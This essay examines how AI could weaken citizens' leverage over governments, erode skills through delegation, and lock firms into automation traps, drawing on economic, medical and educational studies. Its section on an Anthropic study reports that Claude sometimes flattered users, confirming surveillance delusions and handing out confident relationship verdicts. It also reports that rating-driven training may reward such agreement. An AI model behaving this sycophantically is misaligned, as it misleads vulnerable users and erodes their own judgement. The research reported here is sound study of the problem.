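Carvalho (2025) writes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that all advanced economies built welfare states to stave off the threat of socialist revolution. This fits Germany, where Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance in 1883 while banning socialist organisations. It fits Britain's National Health Service less well, since the government that founded it had won a landslide election. Scholars also credit the growth of welfare states to civil servants who copied other countries and employers who wanted healthy workers.

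Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries where citizens are heavily armed aren't noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of that fear, because the Belgian strikers frightened their parliament mainly by stopping work. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who gave more people the vote in 1832, reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

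### The intelligence curse

Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have poorer people and worse governments than countries with more varied economies, which economists call the resource curse. Many are rentier states, which live on resource income rather than taxes on their people's work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the idea to AI, comparing income from AI to the oil income that leaves many rulers with little reason to build schools. Like Harari, Drago and Laine expect the powerful to stop investing in people.

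Today a government that builds a school gets some of the money back, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Once AI does the work, the school brings in no tax revenue. Drago and Laine grant that most parents would still prefer human teachers, but argue that this won't help if nobody with money has a reason to pay for the school. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching whether governments come to rely on AI companies the way Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil, which provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

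Drago and Laine think AI income would be worse for citizens than oil income. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, but AI could replace those people. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them.

This argument assumes that governments can get hold of the money. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the 27 countries of the European Union, most of which tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger, but income moves from wages to capital. If public services grow with demand, the deficit widens by nearly 1% of the economy's output. If foreigners own the new machines, the budget can get worse even when public services don't expand, because income paid abroad escapes the consumption tax and possibly the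 capital tax. European governments might then still depend on their taxpayers but have less to offer them. The intelligence curse is more plausible in countries where the AI companies are based, or in those that find a way to tax them.

Drago and Laine write that powerful actors "don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart". They argue that people matter because they bring in money or can threaten someone's hold on power. Pensioners, young children and people too disabled to work are a counterexample. They pay little or no tax on wages, armies don't want them, and a strike by them would disrupt very little. Yet rich democracies protect them by law and spend a large part of their budgets on them.

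Children, pensioners and disabled people get much of their protection from people who do have leverage. Children have working parents and will be workers themselves. Pensioners vote, and younger voters expect to grow old. In 1977, disabled Americans occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks to make the government enforce a law against discrimination, and unions, churches and the Black Panthers helped them.

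By August 1941 Nazi Germany had gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people, many of whom it regarded as a useless expense. That month Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, warned in a sermon that the same reasoning would condemn wounded soldiers and everyone who grew old. Hitler stopped the gassing programme weeks later, probably in part because he feared for wartime morale. The anger of people the regime still needed gave the victims only limited protection, and doctors and nurses went on killing patients by other means.

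The counterexample of pensioners refutes the claim that every group must support itself economically to have rights. It is less reassuring about a future in which nearly everyone is in a pensioner's position, because few people would still have leverage that the rest could depend on.

### What oil did to democracy

Oil states are less democratic than other states on average, but Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides its oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore examined changes within each country over long periods, using data going back to 1800. If oil harms democracy, countries should become less democratic, or make less progress towards democracy, as they come to depend on oil. Haber and Menaldo found no such pattern.

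Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data and models and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. The paper attributes the difference to who received the money. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until those countries' governments captured it in the 1970s.

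*Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018) argues that poor data on government revenue had kept the dispute going. Using better data, it finds a large effect under many statistical methods. The effect came from changes in government revenue, not from resource income itself.

This supports the bargaining account, because oil frees a government from its taxpayers only if the government gets the money. It also makes one of Drago and Laine's examples look weak. They cite the poverty of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals. Unmined minerals bring in no revenue, and long wars would have impoverished the country anyway.

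The studies are mainly about autocracies that fail to become democracies, rather than democracies that collapse. A windfall or loss from a change in the world price of a country's main export has little political effect in democracies or in very stable autocracies such as Saudi Arabia, but it does change politics in less stable autocracies. The evidence from oil is therefore a stronger warning for people under unstable dictatorships than for voters in democracies such as Canada.

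People without political power are not always poor. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. *The Intelligence Curse* is more careful. It quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality per 1,000 live births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

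Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's welfare state to credible threats of revolt against its rulers. Drago and Laine answer that such a regime can always return to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless. Without the threat of revolt, Omanis would have to rely on their rulers' goodwill, much like the residents of the imaginary town.

The Gulf states also don't fit well with any simple version of the bargaining account. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but have almost no political rights, because the state can deport any of them and admit a replacement. Citizens get the subsidies, even though private employers hardly need their labor.

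### Norway's head start

Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. Its public wealth fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to its finance ministry, warns that other countries may find this hard to copy. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with competent officials and little corruption. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

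So constitutions and norms can outlast a change in where a government gets its money. In the example above, suppose the government would lose 30 by breaking the constitution, because judges would resist, officials would resign and its own supporters would be ashamed. Taking back the vote would then save the government 20 but lose it 35, including the 5 from a general refusal. Citizens keep the vote unless the loss from breaking the constitution falls below 15.

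AI could make it easier for a government to defy the courts. A judge's order takes effect because officials carry it out, and a government that defies the order risks losing officials it needs. If software does their work, few officials are left to resign. Citizens contribute to the state through the legal system, taxes and the security forces, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) lists all three among the contributions that AI could change.

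Norway's institutions survived a huge oil windfall, but its people kept their leverage, so its experience doesn't show whether institutions would survive if citizens lost that leverage. The government gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil. Norwegians staff the country's ministries and firms, and the state still conscripts soldiers, including women since 2015.

Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions resist change, but they think incentives win in the long run. *The Intelligence Curse* gives an example from ancient warfare. Power was in few hands when weapons were made of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have them. It spread once iron could arm much of the population. Changes like this took centuries, so they are a poor guide to how long a modern constitution would hold. Some Greek city-states were close to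 democracies for a couple of hundred years, according to Garfinkel's *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), but early states with democratic elements tended to lose them as they expanded or came under the influence of larger states.

Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is more hopeful about rich countries. Elections give politicians a reason to respond to new problems. If automation puts half the voters out of work, a party that promises to tax AI profits and share the money should do well. Growth could also make the rich more willing to pay, because an extra $1,000 matters less to someone who already has plenty. In the decades after the Second World War, 75% of the countries in the richest fifth of the world were democracies, compared with 9% in the poorest two-fifths.

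This is a good reply as long as governments have to accept election results. But by Boix's own account, people accept democracy only while it suits them better than the alternative, and the alternative becomes more attractive if technology makes it easier to exclude people from voting. Voters might also have nothing useful to vote for. Duvenaud expects every politician to promise to protect jobs, but he told Wiblin that none of them will have a workable way to slow automation. He pointed out that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

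### When police and armies need few people

In February 1917, officers in Petrograd ordered soldiers to fire on crowds, but the soldiers mutinied and joined the crowds. The tsar abdicated within days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that even dictators need supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. If obedient AI could do those jobs, supporters could no longer bring down a dictator by refusing to do them.

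Machines can make a refusal less damaging to a government by doing the work that people refuse to do, or by helping the government crush the refusal. Surveillance software could find the organisers of a strike before it begins. Armed drones could break up a demonstration without any soldier having to decide whether to shoot at his neighbours. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on an internet forum, warns that robot soldiers might follow orders that human soldiers would balk at. A presentation published by NSI (2020), an American research company, makes the same point as Harari about workers and soldiers, and adds that robotic police could control people more easily.

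Human soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup. Automating the army would remove this safeguard, which has worked sometimes but not reliably. French conscripts refused to follow the generals who rebelled against Charles de Gaulle in 1961, but conscripts helped carry out the 1973 coup in Chile, and conscription has not made coups against elected governments any rarer.

A ruler would still need a few people, and they would have a lot of leverage. With $100 million a year to spend on loyalty, the ruler could give 50,000 police officers $2,000 each or 500 drone operators $200,000 each. The operators could still overthrow the ruler, but they would have little reason to do it for anyone else's benefit.

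Citizens would have AI too, and could use it to organise a boycott, check a government's accounts or write a legal challenge. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to Drago and Laine, proposes citizens' assemblies and choosing decision-makers by lot. Boix notes that digital technology has helped opposition movements coordinate and helped states watch them.

Better organisation could raise the chance of people sticking together from 30% to 100%. When the government stood to lose 50 if people refused to cooperate, this would have raised its average loss from rejecting their demands from 15 to 50, well above the 20 they are asking for. When it stands to lose only 5, the average loss rises from 1.5 to 5, still far below 20. AI can help people withdraw their cooperation together, but this gives them little leverage if the government no longer needs their cooperation.

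People could instead make themselves harder to ignore by doing damage. Research summarised in *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) suggests that oil-rich autocracies often struggle with violent challenges but seem to suppress other pressure for change easily. Von Knebel mentions a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades, which might make rulers keen to appease people again. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that states may find mass protests easy to ignore, while a single hacker or saboteur can still disrupt large systems. But most people are neither willing nor able to do harm, so they would not have this kind of leverage. The threat of such attacks also gives governments a good reason to increase surveillance.

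Duvenaud thinks peaceful protest could have the same result. He told Wiblin that if 30% or 40% of people had no job to go to, a state that let them protest as effectively as people can today would collapse, so governments would restrict protest. He may overestimate how active they would be. After the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the villagers had far more free time, but sociologists found that they borrowed fewer library books and dropped out of political organisations. If people without work usually react like this, fewer will protest, and governments will have less reason to restrict protest.

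## How people hand their judgement to machines in daily life

People can lose personal autonomy while employers and governments still need them, by getting out of the habit of judging for themselves. This can happen through a series of small decisions about when to trust a tool or check it, even if each decision is sensible.

### When checking stops paying

Suppose a paralegal uses an AI tool to draft contracts. At first, one draft in ten contains a mistake that would cost her firm $500. Checking a draft takes her 10 minutes, which costs the firm $10, and she catches 80% of the mistakes. Checking saves an average of $40 a draft (0.1 × 0.8 × $500), so she checks them all.

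Then the tool improves, and only one draft in a hundred contains a mistake. Checking a draft now saves $4 on average but still costs $10, so she stops checking, and her employer would agree with her decision.

A year later she is out of practice. She would need 20 minutes to check a draft and would catch only 40% of the mistakes. The firm has also taken on a new type of client, for whom the tool makes a mistake in one draft in twenty. Checking one of these drafts would save $20 and cost $10 if she still had her old skill, but now it would save $10 and cost $20, so she keeps approving drafts unread. She probably doesn't know that the tool has become less reliable, because she would have to check drafts to find out.

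If she needed 100 hours of retraining at $60 an hour, the firm would spend $6,000 to gain $10 a draft, and would need 600 drafts to recover the money. It may well decide to accept the mistakes. This is the delegation cycle, in which a tool gives good answers, checking them stops being worthwhile, people get less practice and become less able to check, and taking the task back becomes expensive.

The cycle does not have to run to the end. If each mistake cost $5,000, checking would save $40 a draft even with the improved tool, and the paralegal would never have stopped checking. She might keep in practice by drafting the hardest contracts herself. Her skill might also fade more slowly than in the example, or she might regain it in an afternoon.

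### How much skill people lose

In *The Glass Cage*, the writer Nicholas Carr argues that years of watching an autopilot wear away the skills pilots need when it stops working. A review of the book in the magazine *The New Atlantis* retells two crashes from 2009. In February, the autopilot of a plane approaching Buffalo, New York, disconnected as the plane was losing lift. The captain pulled back on the controls when he should have pushed forward, and 50 people died. A few months later, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disengaged, a pilot made a similar error, and all 228 people on board died.

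Two crashes are weak evidence for this. The captain at Buffalo had failed several flight tests during his career, and automation has made flying safer overall. Better evidence comes from a small experiment, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), in which Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

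The best-known evidence about AI comes from doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the clinics used the software on some days and not on others, and the doctors found adenomas in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without it.

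The doctors may not have lost any skill. The clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said this heavier workload could explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The mix of patients had also changed, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics were taking more people off their waiting lists. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had earlier found without it. Either the software did not make up for lost skill, or something else had made adenomas rarer or harder to find.

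*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI software, and found no loss of skill. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of patients before they had the software, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors did better with the software, but afterwards neither they nor experienced doctors were measurably better or worse than at the start. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study of 4,712 patients over three years, also found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI, although doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

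These results could all be correct. When their unaided results fell, the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. The Polish doctors also found as many advanced adenomas as before, so they may have missed mainly small growths, which the Norwegian study did not count. Under either explanation, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing their skill. That would be good news, because people can recover their attention faster than a lost skill.

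The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with only their books and notes. Others had a chatbot built on GPT-4, or a version of it that was given the teachers' solutions and told to offer hints without revealing the answer. The plain chatbot raised marks on the practice problems by 48%, and the version with hints raised them by 127%. All the students then took an exam without help. Those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI (about 27 marks out of 100 instead of 32), while those who had received hints scored about the same as students without AI.

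An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the students' most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" The chatbot answered correctly only 51% of the time, but Bastani and colleagues think that skipping the practice did more harm than the wrong answers. Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those given hints overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

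*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in adults within about 15 minutes. In one experiment, 585 people worked on fractions, roughly half of them with a chatbot that already had the answers. After losing access to it, the chatbot users solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had mainly asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task. Participants also lost no money for wrong answers, so the chatbot users' lower scores may reflect reduced effort more than reduced ability.

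### Where the cycle can stop

The Turkish experiment suggests that one way to interrupt the cycle is to build tools that help people do a task without doing it for them. Other studies also support this approach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study with 274 participants, people who received written help with mathematics from ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those who received no help improved by less than 2%. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that AI mentoring can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if it never gives them the answers.

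Making help slightly harder to get may also keep people practising. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles and let them ask an AI for help. They asked more often when help was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the AI was no longer available.

Schools and employers can also test people without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed a stronger sign of AI use generally improved more slowly, except for those linked to two elite contests. The paper favours the explanation that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise more and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. Such tests can therefore identify people who have kept learning, but may not lead others to start learning.

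All these remedies take time or money, so somebody has to value the skill enough to provide them. In aviation, a regulator can require pilots to maintain their skills, and the American regulator has recommended that they use the autopilot less. A law firm whose competitors have stopped checking their drafts may feel that it can't afford to keep checking its own. Nobody tests how well people make personal decisions, such as choosing a career or ending a marriage.

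### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large study of how people let AI guide decisions like these. The study covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Duvenaud was one of their two co-authors.

By one definition, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This is close to a loss of personal autonomy. For example, a woman might use a chatbot when responding to a proposed development that would clear a forest. The chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could get the facts right but pressure her into putting the economy before the forest, against her own values.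 Or she could know what she thinks but, because she is busy, ask the chatbot to write her public comment and send one that misstates her position.

Because a transcript seldom shows what someone values, the study mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause such a loss. A small AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also checked for signs that the loss had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written. To protect privacy, the researchers relied on machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

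| What may be distorted | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral judgement | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

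These are small shares of a very large number of conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% of them would be 76,000. The risk also depends on the topic. About 40% of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle did.

In these conversations, Claude agreed too readily more often than it made things up, which was rare. For instance, it assured people who believed they were under surveillance that they were right. Other users asked whether they had behaved badly or whether a partner was manipulating them, and accepted Claude's confident verdict. Some asked for romantic messages and instructions on when to send them, and apparently sent the messages unchanged. A few wrote afterwards that the words had not felt like their own.

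Users gave a thumbs-up to a larger share of potentially disempowering conversations than of conversations in general. Ratings were lower than usual when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that people had acted against their values. But people who had apparently come to believe something false gave higher ratings than usual. People who like to defer may or may not be giving up their autonomy freely, but a company can't rely on its users to complain about a loss they haven't noticed. Training a chatbot to earn good ratings may teach it to agree with delusions. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers much.

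The problem may be growing. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. People talked more about high-risk topics, but the share also rose within those topics. Anthropic had released new models shortly before the sharp increase, which might have contributed. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or personal conversations may have become a larger part of the rated sample because the models made fewer technical mistakes for people to complain about.

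The general pattern is more reliable than the exact rates. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale had only four levels, and a moderate case rated severe still counted as a success. Severe cases are so rare that small errors matter. If Claude wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it could not distinguish one person who asks every day how to answer her mother from many people who each ask once. It could also miss people who regret taking Claude's advice a month later, since they are unlikely to come back and say so.

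Anthropic was also studying its own product, with its own model as the judge, and outsiders can't examine the private conversations. It had a commercial reason to want low rates but not to find that users prefer the conversations that may harm them, which makes the latter finding more credible. Other companies' chatbots may be better or worse, and Anthropic has released newer models since.

### Persuasion and companionship

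Many of the people in these conversations wanted Claude's opinion, but AI can also influence people who didn't ask for one. Sharma and colleagues cite Jakesch and colleagues (2023), who found that when people wrote with the help of an opinionated language model, the model shifted the opinions in their texts. A good argument can change someone's mind without reducing their autonomy, because it may give them reasons they would endorse on reflection. But someone who accepts a suggested sentence may not have considered any argument, and whoever controls the model can choose which opinions it favours.

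A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that a flattering chatbot made people less willing to make peace in real conflicts. Someone who complains about her husband to such a chatbot may therefore be less inclined to talk to him.

Some people regularly turn to AI for advice or company. According to Sharma and colleagues, two randomised trials from 2025 (Kirk et al. and Luettgau et al.) found no clear long-term benefit to well-being from continued conversations with AI. These results give little reason to think that deferring to a chatbot makes people's lives better, though they don't show that such conversations cause harm.

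Sharma and colleagues found that the users most attached to Claude most often treated it as a substitute therapist, and that treating it as a romantic partner was also common. Some of the most dependent users asked it whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence, the user had no working support from other people, and for them a chatbot may be better than nothing. But a friend who hears the same question for the fifth time will usually point this out. Liu and colleagues similarly note that a good mentor sometimes declines to help so that a student will learn, whereas chatbots rarely refuse.

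### Writing, calculators and maps

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king warns that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop using their memories. He had a point, since few people today can recite an epic poem. But hardly anyone would give up writing to get that ability back, and writing gave people far more to think about than they could have memorised. Calculators and maps also replaced skills and let people attempt more. AI is already doing this for some programmers. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond their reach before AI.

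If this comparison holds, people who worry about AI are counting lost skills and ignoring what those skills were for. Sharma and colleagues partly agree. They think losing a skill matters only if people need it to see the world accurately, know what they value, or act on their values. They don't think forgetting how to navigate by the stars disempowers a sailor who has GPS.

Comparing chatbots to calculators and maps is convincing for most skills, but it is weaker for judgement, because those tools leave much of the judgement to their users. Someone using a calculator still decides which sum to do, and can see that $480 is too much for two coffees even if they can't do long division. A map shows the way to a town, but its user decides whether to go there. People can ask a chatbot to make such judgements for them, including where they should go and whether they were right to want to go there.

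A tool can also change from one kind to the other. Carr points out that early spell-checkers highlighted a possible mistake and left the writer to correct it, so people learned from them. Autocorrect then began fixing mistakes without pointing them out. Later, phone keyboards started suggesting what to say next. The reviewers in The New Atlantis admit that their own spelling has got worse but object much more to the suggested phrases, because people who accept them send their friends a stand-in for themselves.

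### What supervisors need to know

People can supervise a tool without being able to do its task themselves, as long as they can recognise its mistakes. They may need little practice to catch a false alarm, but nearly all the skill needed to do the task to notice an omission. When the software in the Polish clinics marked something harmless, an experienced doctor could dismiss it at a glance. When it failed to mark a growth, the doctor could find it only by searching the bowel as carefully as if the software were off.

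A second source of information can sometimes take the place of skill. In 1995 the GPS antenna of the ocean liner *Royal Majesty* failed, and the ship drifted off course for more than thirty hours before it ran aground. Its officers would have discovered the error if they had compared the GPS with the ship's other navigation system, which was working. They did not need to know how to navigate by the stars to do this. But they lacked the habit of checking, which is hard to keep up when a system is nearly always right.

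A second AI could provide such a comparison, but it may have learned from similar data and make the same mistakes. If the two disagree, a person still has to decide which one is right, or trust a third system to decide. Choudhuri concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to keep improving their own judgement.

Not everyone needs these skills. Patients don't check their surgeons' work, because other surgeons can. But if machines take over the simpler tasks that beginners learn on, there may be too few experts later. Experts may also stop checking the machines' work. FutureEd, an American education think tank, reports on an experiment with 193 teachers in Turkey. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the mathematics experiment, thinks that teachers may be using AI to produce lesson materials with very little input of their own, and that the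 results are not good enough.

A shortage of experts could be hard to detect in advance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that nobody can tell whether AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, because records of AI use show how people apply the skills they have but not whether they are acquiring new ones, and the experiments that measure learning are too small. Employers could therefore see excellent work from young staff for years before discovering that few of them can tell when the AI is wrong.

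People can't rely on experts alone to check a machine's advice about their own lives. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband can ask a lawyer whether it has the law right, and a friend whether it has described the marriage fairly. Neither can decide for her whether the advice fits what she cares about most, so if she has lost the ability to judge that, nobody can check that part of the advice.

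## How separate reasonable choices add up to dependence

Employers could run out of experts even if all of them see the shortage coming. Suppose 1,000 accounting firms train juniors on routine work and hire experienced accountants from one another. A firm that gives the routine work to AI gains 1 unit of profit. But it also stops training juniors, and the resulting shortage of experienced accountants costs the 1,000 firms a total of 10 units, or 0.01 each. The firm still comes out 0.99 ahead, so it delegates, and so do all the others. Each firm then gains 1 unit but loses 0.01 for each of the 1,000 firms that delegated, for a net loss of 9.

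No firm could have done better by deciding differently. If one had kept training juniors while the other 999 stopped, it would have lost 9.99 instead of 9. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Better advice would not prevent it, because an honest adviser, human or machine, would correctly tell each firm that delegating leaves it 0.99 better off.

### Laying off the customers

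Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, find a similar problem with layoffs. People who lose their jobs spend less, so every firm in the industry loses sales. If there are N equal firms, the one that lays off a worker bears only 1/N of that loss.

In the paper's illustrative example, scaled to a wage of $100, AI does a worker's job for $30, which saves $70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay from new work or benefits. Each layoff therefore costs the industry $35 in sales (0.5 × 0.7 × $100). Firms automate the easiest jobs first, and each further job costs more to hand over to AI. A firm with a great many rivals ignores the $35 in lost sales and continues until handing over the next job costs $70. Together the firms would make the most profit by stopping when that cost reaches $35, so they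 automate twice as many jobs as would be best for them. In the model, this excess leaves their profits the same as if none of them had automated, and their workers are poorer.

The result depends on the figures. If AI cost nothing, automating each job would save $100, and the firms would still automate too much but end up richer than without AI. The basic model also covers a single industry whose owners spend none of their profits on its products. In a whole economy, a central bank or government can make up for some lost spending, as it does in a recession, but it would have a harder time replacing a missing generation of accountants.

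Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. His prediction matches how firms in the model would behave, but he may also have been presenting ordinary cost-cutting as foresight.

### How to get out

A firm that refuses to delegate may lose existing customers as well as miss out on the gains. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes a similar problem for firms that could use higher productivity to shorten working hours. A firm that does so loses customers to rivals that expand and cut their prices, and may go bankrupt. If the accounting firms that delegate pass on their savings in lower fees, the one that still trains juniors could also go out of business.

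The example does not fit every case of delegation. With only ten firms, each would bear 1 of the total cost of 10 and gain nothing by delegating. A firm also has good reason to be careful when the damage falls on itself, such as when its staff forget how to do work that it can't hire others to do. The layoff trap disappears if people who lose their jobs soon find others that pay as well. The example also counts only the firms' gains and losses. If clients gain more from lower fees than the firms lose, the public is better off.

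Firms can avoid this outcome by agreement. If 200 of the 1,000 promise to keep training juniors, each gives up 1 but avoids a loss of 2 (200 × 0.01), so the pact is worth joining even if the other 800 delegate. But each outsider also avoids a loss of 2 without giving up anything, and any member that breaks its promise gains 0.99, so the pact needs enforcement. The Swiss village of Törbel has long limited the cows on its shared summer pasture. Under a rule from 1517, nobody could send up more cows than they could feed over the winter. Villagers could count each other's cows, but firms can't easily see how much work a rival has given to AI, and competition law may forbid them to agree on it.

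Governments can enforce rules that firms can't. A charge of more than 0.99 on each firm that delegates would keep all of them training juniors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated job can correct excessive automation, but a tax on profits can't, because the decisions that earn a firm the most before a 20% tax also earn it the most afterward. Britain has charged large employers 0.5% of their payroll since 2017 and let them spend the money on apprenticeships. Fewer people then started apprenticeships, so the details of such a scheme matter. A government can bind only the firms in its own territory, and if it fears that they will lose to foreign rivals, it is in the same position as the accounting firms.

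### Forster, Ellul, Anders and Winner

The characters in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) have reached the end of such a process. Each lives alone in a small underground room where buttons bring food, music, medical care and conversation with friends. They know their own duties in running the Machine that provides all this, but there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". When the music starts to jar and the bathwater starts to smell, people complain to a committee and then get used to it. Eventually the apparatus that repairs the Machine also breaks down, and everyone who depends on the Machine dies. The story isn't evidence, but it raises a danger missing from the accounting example, that people may adjust to each small failure and so not look for a way back until it is too late.

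Jacques Ellul tried to explain why such a system would keep growing. By "technique" he meant any method worked out rationally for maximum efficiency, including advertising and management as well as machines. He argued that once one technique measurably outperforms the rest, people no longer have a real choice. Each technique also creates problems that call for more techniques. Factories drew workers into cities, which then needed sewers, police and traffic control. AI has a similar effect on hiring. Applicants use it to send out hundreds of applications, employers use it to sort them, and applicants then need it to write applications that the sorting software ranks highly. Both sides may be worse off than when people wrote and read applications themselves, but neither side can go back on its own.

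Ellul's argument overlooks the fact that somebody chooses the measure by which a method counts as efficient. He was less fatalistic than his reputation suggests. In a foreword to the American edition, he wrote that events would follow his description if people gave up their responsibility, which implies that a different outcome was possible.

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who had fled to the United States, added a motive other than profit. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he describes visiting an exhibition of new machines in California with a friend, who fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought his friend was ashamed of how clumsy his hands were beside such perfect instruments. He called this feeling Promethean shame, the embarrassment at having been born rather than manufactured. One friend's gesture is weak evidence of a general emotion, and plenty of people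 feel proud of machines or annoyed by them. But someone who did feel this shame might defer to a machine even when his own judgement was just as good, and would not want the task back.

People's aims can also change to suit their tools. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner called this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". Suppose a school wants its pupils to argue well and buys software to mark their essays. The software marks structure and spelling better than it marks argument, so teachers concentrate on those. Ten years later the school may sincerely define good writing as whatever the software can mark. It then has no reason to have teachers mark the essays again, because the software can assess everything the school now counts as good writing.

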